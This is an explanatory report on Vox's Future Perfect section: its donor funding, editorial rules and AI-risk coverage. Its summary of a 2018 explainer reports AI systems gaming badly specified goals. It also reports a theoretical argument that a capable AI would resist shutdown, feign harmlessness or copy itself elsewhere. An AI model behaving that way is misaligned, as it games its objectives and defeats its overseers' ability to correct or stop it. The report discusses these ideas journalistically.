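# Vox's Future Perfect: donor-funded reporting on AI risk

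## What Future Perfect is and how donor-funded reporting works

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It covers global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other subjects that its writers think are very important and get too little attention. Vox launched it on 15 October 2018 with articles, a newsletter and a podcast. By August 2022 it had a team of nine, and private donations paid for part of the work, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry.

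Readers of Future Perfect's AI stories, such as the May 2024 report that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticize the company, have good reason to ask who paid for the reporting. Donors who fund journalism about AI may have firm views on how dangerous the technology is, and may own shares in the companies that build it. Most readers cannot check a story about an AI lab themselves, so they rely on Vox to choose and report it independently of its donors.

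Vox is a business that started in 2014 as a site for explaining the news rather than breaking it. In July 2026 Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's media and technology holding company, announced that it had completed its purchase of the site. Six weeks later Vox laid off four people and narrowed its coverage to changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. AI is not named on that list, though it could fit under several of the headings. Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*, cites a source who said the layoffs had nothing to do with the sale.

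### Effective altruism and the founding idea

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with given resources. In Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Dylan Matthews, the section's lead writer, contrasted this approach with that of John Paul Getty, who he said cared a lot about art but did not ask where his money could do the most good. Matthews had taken the idea further than most by giving a kidney to a stranger in 2016. The donation became the subject of the section's first podcast episode, Vox's *How to save a stranger's life* (2018).

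The movement's usual causes are global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and it took up AI as one of those risks. If actions are judged by how much good they do, and people not yet born count too, then a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than the deaths it caused at the time, and even an unlikely one deserves some work now. Many effective altruists came to think that advanced AI could cause such a disaster. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first staff writers, made a version of this argument in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview with a careers-advice group from the movement. She began with existing systems, such as a game-playing program that hacks the game to give itself a high score and a program that advises on parole and produces racially skewed results. She argued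 that more powerful systems built with the same techniques would fail in the same ways, with worse consequences. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, remarked that the worry had once been contrarian but had since become widely accepted.

Matthews told Nieman Lab that the section grew out of a sense that traditional journalism gave too little space to some "really important topics with impacts on human beings." In *Future Perfect*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in October 2019, Piper traced the idea to an old argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, who later co-founded Vox. Both were then at the Washington Post, covering the minutiae of Senate procedure. Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." Piper didn't think this was quite true, but she described Future Perfect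 as a move in that direction. She said it assumes an audience that cares about the most important questions in the world, just as sports journalism assumes an audience that cares about sports.

By her account, the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the first year, wanted room for coverage less tied to the news cycle. It had no particular attachment to effective altruism and gave little editorial direction. Matthews and Klein brought the effective altruist views, which they had held before the grant existed.

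Piper insisted that the section was not a project of the effective altruism movement. Neither side wanted the movement's name on it, partly because journalists need to be free to report on the movement itself. She said that if GiveWell, the charity evaluator to which the section often sent readers, were fraudulently buying yachts, Future Perfect would cover it in detail. She also said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, and told Wiblin and Harris that she had taken the job for that reason.

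### Why advertising pays poorly for it

Advertisers pay for views, so an article's ad revenue depends on how many people open it, regardless of how much it matters to them. Each visit brings in very little. Wiblin guessed a tiny fraction of a cent, or nothing for a reader like him with an ad blocker. Piper said she knew little about Vox's finances but thought that sounded about right.

Stories about the politics of the day do best under such a system. Piper's most-read article in her first months argued that billionaires have better ways to pursue their goals than running for president. It came out on the day of an announcement by Howard Schultz, a billionaire considering a run. She said a review of the research on job-skills programs in poor countries would never get that response. By her figures from the autumn of 2019, about 10,000 people read nearly everything the section published, and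 articles on global health seldom reached many others. Her article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days.

Slow work also costs more because the reporter publishes less. Piper aimed to finish a story every working day but published about four a week. Her explainer *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* ran to more than 5,000 words and took several weeks to write and several more to revise. At her usual pace, she could have written a dozen or more ordinary articles in that time.

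Piper's own evidence suggests that Vox would have covered AI even without donors. She told the conference that AI stories do "pretty well" with readers. When the moderator asked whether the section's traffic could have supported it without grants, she said Vox had plans to keep the writers in any case. They would probably have written more about AI and plant-based meat, and less about the subjects that few people click on. So the argument that advertising leaves important topics undercovered is strong for malaria but rather weak for AI. A grant could still give AI reporters more time and free them from the page-view targets that many other Vox departments had to meet. That matters more for an investigation that may come to nothing than for an article about a new model.

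Vox also raises money from readers. It began asking them for contributions in 2020, and *Vox's audience support program, explained* says that it could not rely on advertising alone. Memberships now bring in a "good portion" of revenue, editor-in-chief Swati Sharma told Tobitt (2026) in *How Vox is using Patreon to grow reader revenue and interaction*, though the company does not publish figures. Grants are unlikely to replace the rest of the revenue that journalism as a whole has lost. Wiblin pointed out that charitable giving is a small part of the economy, that journalism could hope for a few percent of it at most, and that newspapers used to earn far more from subscriptions. Donors can pay for only a minority of stories, so it matters how those stories are chosen.

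### Grants, firewalls and disclosures

American tax law lets a foundation pay a company like Vox for a piece of work, without buying a share of the business, if the work serves a charitable purpose and the foundation tracks the spending. Readers who send Vox money get no tax deduction, and Vox tells them that their contributions are not charitable donations. The Rockefeller grant of $380,000 over 14 months let Vox hire several writers, an editor and a social media manager, and move Matthews from the politics beat to Future Perfect full time. The grant did not pay per article or set a traffic requirement. Vox also kept the advertising revenue from the section's pages.

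A gift of this sort is a restricted grant, which the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose, such as one section or a narrower project. For example, Rest of World's *Reporting Global Tech Stories* lists $200,000 that the Ford Foundation gave the technology magazine in March 2023 for a one-year reporting fellowship, under a Ford program on the future of work and workers. That money can affect coverage without anyone at Ford reading a draft, because it gives the magazine a reporter it would not otherwise have had, working on a subject Ford cares about.

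An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say over what journalists report or how. Proof News, an outlet for data-driven reporting, uses wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which an outlet keeps full authority over its content and puts a firewall between "news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue." Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with restricted grants, which fund coverage of a particular subject. The magazine Filter concedes in its *Editorial Independence Policy* that restricted grants may affect which areas it covers, but says its income may not affect editorial decisions in any other way. Its editors control the viewpoints, and it labels the articles those grants pay for.

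Vox (2026) makes a broader promise in *Ethics and Guidelines at Vox.com*, which says that advertising, membership and grant income does not influence the content its editorial teams create, and that it will never remove an article at a funder's direction. Outsiders cannot see whether Vox follows these rules. Even if everyone there does, an editor can still guess what would please a donor whose grant is up for renewal. Piper told the 2019 conference that Future Perfect would probably turn down direct funding from Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety work that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. She said such money would make it harder for readers, "and possibly us," to believe that the writers could speak their minds.

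When an outlet has a financial or personal connection to the subject of a story, the usual remedy is to disclose it in a note to readers. Readers can then be more skeptical of the story, but the connection remains, and they can't see how much, if at all, it affected the article. Disclosure also doesn't help if an editor drops a story because it would embarrass a funder, since there is no published article to carry the note.

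Vox's present rule is to disclose when it writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship." The word "current" excludes a grant that ended last year, and "company," read literally, excludes a foundation or a private donor who owns part of an AI lab. Vox may well disclose such ties anyway, since it also has a general policy of declaring conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate," but that leaves the decision to an editor.

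In an older version of the same page, Vox (2018) said that grants did not affect editorial independence but made no specific commitment to disclose them. That commitment was in place by 20 November 2025, when Vox revised the page.

### Two questions about the money

Donor money could distort a newsroom's reporting on AI while also making possible reporting that would otherwise not exist. Assessing these two effects requires different evidence.

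One question is whether the stories were true, which can be judged from documents, the replies of the companies concerned, and any corrections Vox had to print. A donor's motives don't help answer it, because a contract contains the same clauses no matter who paid the salary of the reporter who obtained it.

The other question is whether money decided which stories Vox told. Checking the stories for accuracy can't answer it, because a section could print nothing false and still give readers a lopsided picture by covering one danger often and another seldom, or by avoiding critical coverage of its funders. Answering it requires comparing what the writers covered before and after a grant, examining how they treated their funders, and estimating what Vox would have published without the money.

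The writers' own convictions make that comparison harder. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she hoped wider coverage would lead the families and friends of AI safety researchers to see the work as important, rather than as some odd Silicon Valley cult. She believed it was important without being paid to. An emphasis on AI risk in Future Perfect is therefore weak evidence that a donor influenced any particular article. Donors may have mattered more by funding the jobs of writers with those views and giving them time to report.

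## The 2018 launch grant and the money since

Future Perfect launched with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, a New York charity built on the Standard Oil fortune. The foundation's spokesman, Matt Herrick, told Nieman Lab that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take "big, bold ideas," and that new people and organizations with money were coming forward to bet on them. Vox would look at what those bets did for society. Rockefeller's reason for the grant thus had little to do with effective altruism; it wanted reporting on big philanthropy. The second season of the section's podcast covered that subject. Piper described it in 2019 as being about how donors shape the movements they give to, "for good and sometimes for ill."

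The section's interest in effective altruism came from its staff. Piper first heard about the grant at one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in 2018, where Matthews was telling people about it. On launch day she introduced the section on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a comment under *Vox has a new department Future Perfect covering the world* (2018). She wrote that Future Perfect would aim to cover every cause the movement discusses a lot, though in different proportions from those its most involved members would choose. She also planned to explain things that some people in the movement had known for years and others still misunderstood, and her first example was the case for worrying about AI. AI risk was therefore on the section's agenda from launch day, when its only known outside funder was a foundation whose stated interest was poverty.

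Spread evenly over its 14 months, the $380,000 came to about $27,000 a month. Piper listed a team of five: herself, Matthews and Abby Higgins as writers, Vox's senior policy editor Elbert Ventura, and the engagement manager Sammy Fries, who ran the newsletter. That is about $65,000 a year for each of them, which would have to cover employer taxes and health insurance as well as salary. Nieman Lab also named a podcast producer, Byrd Pinkerton, which lowers the figure to about $54,000. Matthews and Ventura were both senior, and unless some of the six worked for the section only part of the time, Vox must have paid a good share of the cost itself.

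If the 14 months ran from the launch, the grant had about two months left when Piper spoke at the October 2019 conference. She told the audience that the section would do more good at twice the size, "so we'll take your money." With more people, she said, it could take chances on stranger stories and on stories that took longer or needed reporting on the ground.

### Donors closer to the movement

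The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry lists the section's major donors, citing Vox's October 2021 page *Support Future Perfect*. The donors after Rockefeller are James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023).

The first and last of these are nearly the same donor. McClave is the president of BEMC, a private foundation in Connecticut, and contributed $18.4 million to it in 2021, according to the tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings. McClave was also an early investor in the AI lab Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company.

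| Donor | Year | Amount on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | $380,000 |
| James McClave | 2020 | none |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 | none for the section |
| BEMC Foundation | 2021 | $611,527 |
| BEMC Foundation | 2022 | $1,834,581 |
| BEMC Foundation | 2023 | $611,527 |
| BEMC Foundation | 2024 | $2,418,054 |

The table has gaps because individual donors, unlike American private foundations, don't have to publish tax returns that name each recipient. BEMC made no grants in 2020, so McClave seems to have given that year's money personally, and neither he nor Vox appears to have published the amount.

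Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, paid Vox Media $130,686 for "media" in the 2022 tax year, according to Siviq's *Vox Media LLC*. The payment may be connected with Future Perfect, but the year is later than the dates on the donor list, and nonprofits also pay Vox Media for other things. Travel Portland, for example, paid it $400,000 for a "Top Chef Campaign."

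The donor list also predates a 2022 grant from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud.

### What BEMC's tax returns add

BEMC's record is by far the most complete. In 2021 it paid Future Perfect $611,527 and approved another $2,446,108 for later years. Grantable's *Bemc Foundation*, a profile compiled from the same kind of filings, lists a single grant of $1,834,581 in 2022. BEMC's 2023 return, also on Siviq, lists another $611,527 for Future Perfect. The 2022 and 2023 payments add up to exactly the amount approved in 2021, so the 2022 grant almost certainly went to Vox as well. The total commitment was about $3.06 million.

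This money seems to have made the section a good deal bigger. BEMC's first grant is dated 12 July 2021. Four days later Piper advertised on the EA Forum for three full-time, one-year fellows. The forum's entry on the section listed four people that November and eight in December, and a ninth had joined by August 2022. The timing doesn't prove that the grant caused the hiring, and Vox might have hired some of them anyway. But a publisher that relied largely on advertising probably wouldn't have doubled a section whose global health articles few people opened without this money. The expansion is the best public evidence that a donor paid for journalism that Vox would not otherwise have produced. It's weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the larger team also covered other subjects. In April 2022, for instance, the section started a series on preparing for future pandemics.

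BEMC's payments averaged almost $1.4 million a year from 2021 to 2024, about four times the yearly rate of the Rockefeller grant. Some of the 2024 money may have been for later years, so the difference in annual budgets could be smaller.

Vox also received much of this money well before spending it. The 2023 payment arrived in June of that year, and Vox reported the following March that it had used $357,774, a little under 60%. Advance payment gives a section some protection because a donor who dislikes an article can't withhold money that has already arrived, though the donor can still refuse to renew. By the end of 2023, BEMC had paid everything it had promised and had approved nothing further, so the $2.4 million it gave in 2024 required a new decision.

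Grantable doesn't give the month of that payment, so BEMC may have decided on it before or after Piper's first report on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. Either way, BEMC, the section's largest known donor, had a renewal to consider at about the time Future Perfect was doing its best-known work on an AI lab. Nothing in the filings suggests that anyone at Vox tried to please BEMC or that BEMC asked for anything.

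In its 2021 and 2023 returns, BEMC gave the purpose of its grants as funding the section's operations, and named no subject. In the return for 2024, it instead wrote that the section had expanded its coverage of AI safety, public health, animal welfare, economic development and policymaking during the year. This reads like something Vox wrote for the donor afterwards. AI safety comes first, but the list includes nearly everything Future Perfect writes about, so it is poor evidence that BEMC paid for more stories on AI, though it does mean that BEMC knew what coverage it was funding.

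BEMC made six grants from 2021 to 2024. Four went to Future Perfect and two, worth $5 million together, went to GiveWell. Vox received slightly more than half of the total money. These grants give BEMC clear ties to effective altruism, which Rockefeller never had.

It also means that one foundation supports both Future Perfect and GiveWell, which the section recommends to its readers. Piper said in 2019 that people who gave through GiveWell in 2018 and named Vox as their reason had donated about $250,000. The section was recommending GiveWell before BEMC made its first grant, so the foundation's money can't be the reason for the recommendation. Readers deciding where to donate might still want to know about the connection.

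### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy is not on the list of major donors, and no grant from it to Future Perfect is publicly known, although its size and interest in AI safety would make it an obvious funder. This is consistent with Piper's 2019 statement that the section would probably turn such money down. However, the list is only good evidence up to October 2021, and it might omit small gifts from any period.

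People have moved between Vox and Open Philanthropy, even if money hasn't. Matthews left Vox for Open Philanthropy in October 2025 (Roush 2025, *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*). Ten months later Bryan Walsh, the Vox editorial director responsible for Future Perfect, joined the same organization, by then called Coefficient Giving, as a senior editor and writer (Roush 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*).

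Matthews was a longtime effective altruist, and Walsh had published a book on existential risks in 2019, so it isn't surprising that they took jobs at a funder that works on these issues. Neither move is a sign that their earlier articles were slanted. The general worry is still reasonable, because a journalist who would like to work for a grant-maker one day has a reason to go easy on it, and a firewall between donors and editors doesn't remove that reason.

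### Vox's written rules

Vox largely tightened its rules on outside money between 2024 and 2026. Its older ethics page was still in force in June 2024, so the first stories on OpenAI's exit agreements came out under it. The page's section on conflicts of interest covered grants in two sentences and mentioned only "grant organizations" as their source.

In the July 2026 version of the page, Vox gives grants their own heading, alongside advertising and membership, and acknowledges that philanthropic money comes from individuals as well as organizations. McClave's 2020 gift would have been an example of individual funding. Vox also added a disclosure rule and a promise never to take down an article at a funder's direction, where the older page mentioned only advertisers.

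The new page mentions only disclosure and omits recusal, which means keeping a journalist off a story in which they have a personal interest. Under the older rules, a writer with a conflict would be "recused from a story and/or publicly disclose" it when editors thought that appropriate. Vox staff must still follow separate company-wide guidelines, which may include recusal.

The new page is more precise about advertising than about grants. A sponsor of "Presented by" content may choose which content to support but has no control over what it contains. Vox doesn't explain whether a foundation may choose in the same way. In practice, a foundation can at least choose a section, since BEMC's grants were only for Future Perfect.

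Future Perfect also had its own statement, which Vox still printed on Matthews's author page in 2025. According to the statement, grants from foundations and individuals paid for part of the section, and the section made its editorial decisions separately from fundraising. The statement also acknowledged that writers might cover organizations they had personally donated to, which would be disclosed when relevant.

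That last part is somewhat at odds with the site's general rule, in both versions, that staff should not donate to causes if doing so could compromise their coverage. Effective altruists tend to give a lot to charity and to choose carefully where they give, so a strict reading of the rule would have made it difficult for them to write about the organizations they knew best. Disclosure was a reasonable compromise, but it depends on writers and editors judging correctly when a donation is relevant.

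The statement did not name any donors, and neither version of the ethics page commits Vox to publishing their names or how much they gave. Vox published the 2021 donor page, but almost all the amounts that are public come from the donors. Rockefeller's spokesman told a reporter how much it gave, and BEMC reported its grants in tax returns that the law required it to file. A reader in 2024 who wanted to know who was paying for an article on AI would have had to search for tax documents, and BEMC's return for that year would not yet have existed.

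### A new owner and a narrower site

James Murdoch's purchase of Vox became public on 21 May 2026, when Noveck (2026) reported it in *James Murdoch vows 'ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations' as he takes over*. Murdoch's company, Lupa Systems, paid more than $300 million for roughly half of Vox Media, according to Manfredi (2026) in *FTC Greenlights James Murdoch's Vox, New York Magazine Acquisition*. The Federal Trade Commission ended its review early, and Lupa Systems announced on 8 July that it had completed the purchase.

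Lupa bought Vox, New York Magazine and the podcast network. Owens notes in *Is Vox in good hands?* that the deal excluded The Verge, Eater, SB Nation, Popsugar and The Dodo. The three businesses Lupa bought keep the Vox Media name and their chief executive, Jim Bankoff.

The sale matters here mainly because Lupa would now have to decide what to do if the grants stopped. BEMC's known payments to Future Perfect total less than 2% of what Lupa paid for the company. That amount is unlikely to give a donor any leverage over the owner, but it could determine whether one small section has a staff.

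Income from readers is less likely to play that role. Vox offers its members extra newsletters, podcasts and videos and access to its journalists, and takes one-time contributions of any size. It also sells memberships through Patreon, a site where people pay writers and artists directly. Press Gazette's *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (2026) quotes editor-in-chief Swati Sharma calling Vox the "first national newsroom to use Patreon at scale." Members support Vox as a whole, so its managers can spend the money on any subject, whereas they must spend a grant restricted to Future Perfect on that section.

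Future Perfect's audience makes the section an awkward fit for a site trying to grow. Izzie Ramirez, its former deputy editor, said in *An ex-Vox editor is building a 'Teen Vogue for the 2030s'* (Williams, 2026) that much of its readership and writing leaned toward older and very well educated people and policymakers. Reaching policymakers might be almost all that matters to a donor who wants governments to take AI risk seriously, but it is worth nothing extra to an advertiser paying by the view.

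In August 2026, Vox laid off four people and settled on its five areas of coverage. Katz reported that Sharma's stated aim was to free up resources for work central to Vox's journalism, audience and future growth. Future Perfect was still running four days later, when Roush reported Walsh's departure and described it in the present tense as the part of Vox that covers "the policies, people, and forces" that could make the future better for everyone.

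In about a year, Future Perfect lost Matthews, its founding lead writer; Ramirez, its deputy editor; and Walsh, the director above them. Walsh had also overseen the technology, climate and world teams, according to *Overwhelmed by headlines these days*, a Vox email introducing his newsletter. Ramirez quit earlier in 2026, before Walsh left, to start a magazine called Ardently. As of early December 2026, no successor to Walsh or Ramirez is publicly known.

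It is also not known who is paying now. BEMC is the most recent donor on public record, and its last recorded payment was in 2024. BEMC still had $33.4 million in assets at the end of that year, so it could have afforded to continue. Grantable had no later tax return when it updated its profile of the foundation in September 2026.

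## How the section has covered AI risk

Future Perfect began covering AI within weeks of its launch. On 2 November 2018, Vox published Piper's *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, in which she wrote that Musk was far from alone in his fear. Her much longer explainer, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, followed on 21 December.

### The 2018 explainer

Piper organized the explainer around nine questions a newcomer might ask. She began with the difference between narrow AI, which beats people at one task such as chess, and general AI, which would surpass them at many. Nobody had built general AI, but she argued that narrow systems were becoming less narrow. Programmers had once written separate rules for recognizing images and for playing games, but newer systems learned to do both from data, using much the same methods. Computing power was getting about ten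 times cheaper every decade, and some methods that had looked useless worked once researchers used more of it. An AI that was good at engineering might also build a better AI, which could build a better one still, and progress could become very fast.

In Piper's account, the danger of AI comes from the gap between the goal people give a system and what they actually want. She took examples from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and scored them on how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

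To explain how this could lead to catastrophe, Piper relied on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any system with a goal has reason to gather resources, improve itself and resist shutdown, because these help it reach the goal. A chess program that could win more games by taking over extra computers would do so without any hostility to people. A smarter system might foresee that its operators would turn it off if it made them nervous, and so act harmless or copy itself elsewhere over the internet. Many companies and governments would be building such systems, so everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious of them.

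Her conclusion was more modest than the headline. She wrote that experts disagreed about how soon advanced AI would come and how badly it could go, and that this uncertainty made it sensible to start the research early. She also included skeptics such as Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising very unlikely but still wanted people to work on precautions.

The weakest step in Piper's argument is from game glitches to extinction. The glitches are good evidence that systems exploit badly chosen goals, but much poorer evidence that a system will one day be able to plan against its operators. For that claim, Piper relied mainly on Omohundro's theoretical argument. She also wrote that most AI experts thought AI posed a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change. Her reason was that analysts of existential risk don't expect climate change to kill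 everyone. But those analysts are a different group from AI experts, and people who choose to study extinction are probably more worried about AI than most.

Piper disclosed in the text that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose work she was describing. The first donation came before Future Perfect existed, so readers could see that she had supported the cause before any foundation paid her to write about it.

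The press had already covered AI danger by 2018. Piper opened with famous warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and she cited two opposing op-eds by AI researchers. It was probably much rarer for a general news site to explain the whole argument, including why nobody could simply unplug the machine. Piper used an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, so few newsrooms would have had a reason to assign a reporter to it.

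In November 2020 the EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings on effective altruism, included the article near the start of its chapter on AI. Effective altruists had been writing about AI for years, so the choice of a Vox article suggests that they had few explanations as easy to follow. The EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* entry reports that many people praised the article as rigorous yet accessible, though praise from that forum is weak evidence that it would persuade a skeptic.

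The people Piper wrote about welcomed the attention too. She had quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. CHAI (2018) announced the article on its website under the heading "CHAI Influences Vox Article," although the post itself mentions only the quotations.

### How Piper chose AI stories

At the 2019 conference, Piper said she found many stories by reading the EA Forum and academic journals and by talking to people. She invited audience members to email her ideas related to effective altruism. She wrote long explainers about AI and shorter articles about new advances, in which she discussed how someone concerned about the long-term future might think about the news. She was surprised by how many readers wanted articles about mistakes in published research, another of the section's subjects.

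A reporter who looks for stories on the movement's forum will tend to find stories about the movement's concerns, so this routine alone could explain much of the section's emphasis on catastrophic risk.

Piper also worried that publicity about AI might do harm. Her articles might teach millions of people a simple story, that tech companies will probably do something stupid and governments should regulate them before they do. Those people might then be harder to reach with a more complicated story, that anyone who builds advanced AI, including a government or a nonprofit, will run into very hard technical problems, and that even rules that look cautious may not prevent a bad result.

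Piper asked the effective altruists in the room to email her when they thought an article was causing problems, and said their views on where to put more emphasis were helpful. Reporters often ask readers for criticism, but Piper was asking one side of a debate how to present that debate. An editorial firewall doesn't cover this kind of influence because no money changes hands.

### Reporting on OpenAI

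In April 2019 Vox published Piper's interview with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders. A month earlier OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, had announced a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit board. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the public. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) repeated Vox's illustration of the cap. Jeff Bezos reportedly put $250,000 into Google in 1998, a stake that would have grown to more than $3 billion, but under OpenAI's rule he would have received $25 million.

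Brockman told Piper that "not enough gets done in a nonprofit." He also said that OpenAI no longer thought it safe to assume that giving everyone access to very powerful AI would turn out well, and that the company still lacked a way to represent the wider public in its decisions. This reporting was original but comfortable, since OpenAI had reason to talk about an unpopular change it needed to explain.

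The interview became more useful when OpenAI tried to change its structure again. In late 2024, Piper asked in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* how much the new company would owe the nonprofit for giving up control. Estimates ran from $37 billion to $80 billion. Some experts thought the low figure covered only what was easy to measure, such as patents and business agreements. The nonprofit also controlled the company, and shares with control are often worth about 40% more than shares without it. It also owned all the profits above the cap, which could be enormous if OpenAI built the AI it wanted to build.

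Piper took several figures and quotations from other outlets, including The Information and Reuters. She added interviews with experts in nonprofit law, a statement from OpenAI's board chairman and an explanation of rules that most coverage had skipped. One expert, Timothy Ogden, told her he was "baffled at the lack of curiosity" about where the nonprofit's value would go. Donors can reasonably hope to fund this kind of work, because it takes time and the subject sounds dull.

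She was also fairly gentle with the company, so the article offers little evidence that Future Perfect campaigns against AI labs. She recalled Brockman and Sutskever's enthusiasm for the cap in 2019 and concluded that if there had been a bait-and-switch, it was unintentional. She advised readers to wait and see whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Nonprofit Quarterly had already argued in 2019, based partly on her interview, that OpenAI should give up its nonprofit status.

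### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Piper covered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Companies spending more than $100 million to train an AI model would have had to write a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the model down. According to Fortune (2024), opponents included much of Big Tech, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. They called the bill vague and broad.

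In *Inside the fight over California's new AI bill*, Piper (2024) interviewed state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and put critics' objections to him one by one. She asked who would decide which risks were unreasonable, and whether Meta would stop releasing models that other developers could use freely. Wiener replied that he had rejected both a licensing requirement and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. He had also amended the bill so that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled.

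Later in the interview, Piper sounded more like an ally. She described the bill as wildly popular everywhere except Silicon Valley, citing a poll in which 77% of Californians supported it. She also told Wiener that she struggled as a reporter to convey to people outside San Francisco how high the stakes of AI were.

Piper didn't ask Wiener about the bill's links to effective altruism. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wiener has said that the Center for AI Safety, a think tank connected to the movement, contributed ideas while he was drafting the bill. The connection was already part of the debate over the bill, and Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had dismissed a list of its supporters as "EA just doing EA things." Piper, an effective altruist herself, would have lost little by asking, and Wiener could have answered a charge that readers were likely to hear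 elsewhere.

Future Perfect may also have influenced the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), legislators widened its whistleblower protections following a June committee recommendation, shortly after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. An open letter from AI workers came out around the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much the reports contributed.

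#### Did Vox get the penalties right?

After the legislature passed the bill in late August, a reader questioned a sentence in Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*. Piper had written that companies skipping the required safety work would be liable if their AI led to a "mass casualty event" or more than $500 million in damage, but the reader could find no such threshold for the penalties.

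The reader was right. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses mass casualties and the $500 million figure in its definition of "critical harm," the kind of disaster developers had to take reasonable care to prevent. The penalties, in another part of the bill, have a much lower threshold. The attorney general could seek a fine for a violation that caused at least one death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

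Another reader defended Vox by pointing out that the bill's main duties were about preventing critical harm, so a developer that had met them would not owe a fine just because someone used its model to injure one person. But that doesn't mean a developer that had broken those duties could be fined only after a catastrophe.

Two summaries from August 2024, one by a law firm and one by an AI-risk nonprofit, support this reading. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) both describe the test for civil penalties as actual harm or an imminent threat. The institute adds that a court could order a developer to fix a dangerous model before any critical harm occurred. An out-of-date draft can't explain Vox's error either, because earlier versions of the bill had broader penalties,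 according to Morgan Lewis.

Vox's mistake was limited. Piper correctly described the disasters the bill aimed to prevent, but made the bill look milder than it was while opponents were complaining that it went too far. The reader had seen similar statements elsewhere, so the mistake looks more like a common misreading than a favor to the bill's backers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and no court had to interpret the clause.

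### Explainers, opinion and original reporting

Vox's *Kelsey Piper* page gives a rough idea of the mix. In mid-2024, six of her ten latest articles listed there were about AI. Judging by their headlines and summaries, two were opinion pieces about AI forecasts, two were the reports on OpenAI's exit agreements, one explained SB 1047, and one was the Wiener interview. The other four articles covered bird flu, synthetic DNA, birth rates and election betting. That was an unusually busy time for AI news, and her output as a whole was more varied. By August 2022 she had published more than 300 articles, on subjects from deworming to electoral reform.

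| Kind of article | Examples | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The 2018 case for taking AI seriously; *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (2024) | Published research, public documents, experts |
| Opinion | *Where AI predictions go wrong* (2024); *OpenAI's Sora 2 is an unholy abomination* (2025) | The writer's own judgment |
| Reporting from open interviews | Brockman and Sutskever (2019); Wiener (2024); OpenAI's restructuring (2024) | People who agreed to speak on the record |
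| Reporting from exclusive material | Two reports on OpenAI's exit agreements (May 2024) | Confidential documents and sources |

Some articles fit more than one row. Piper's article on OpenAI's restructuring, for example, is partly an explainer of nonprofit law.

Only the two stories in the last row rest on material no other outlet had, and both came from one investigation. The section has therefore covered many AI topics but had few scoops. For most of its history, Future Perfect mainly explained AI risk and argued about it, which is useful to readers but easier for another publication to replace than exclusive reporting.

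The exclusive reporting also depended on Piper, who wrote both of the May 2024 reports. By the fall of 2025 Vox listed her as a contributing editor instead of a senior writer, and colleagues such as Bryan Walsh and Sigal Samuel were writing about AI for the section. A donor who wants more investigations of AI labs would need to pay for a reporter with Piper's sources, and a larger team might not include one.

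### Distant catastrophe and present harms

Critics of the AI-risk movement say that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Among the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the term TESCREAL for a group of ideas about humanity's future that includes effective altruism. A writer in Prospect who shares their criticism argues that people are worse at solving problems further from their own experience. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes a similar split between people concerned about risks that sound like science fiction and people alarmed by today's chatbots and fake videos.

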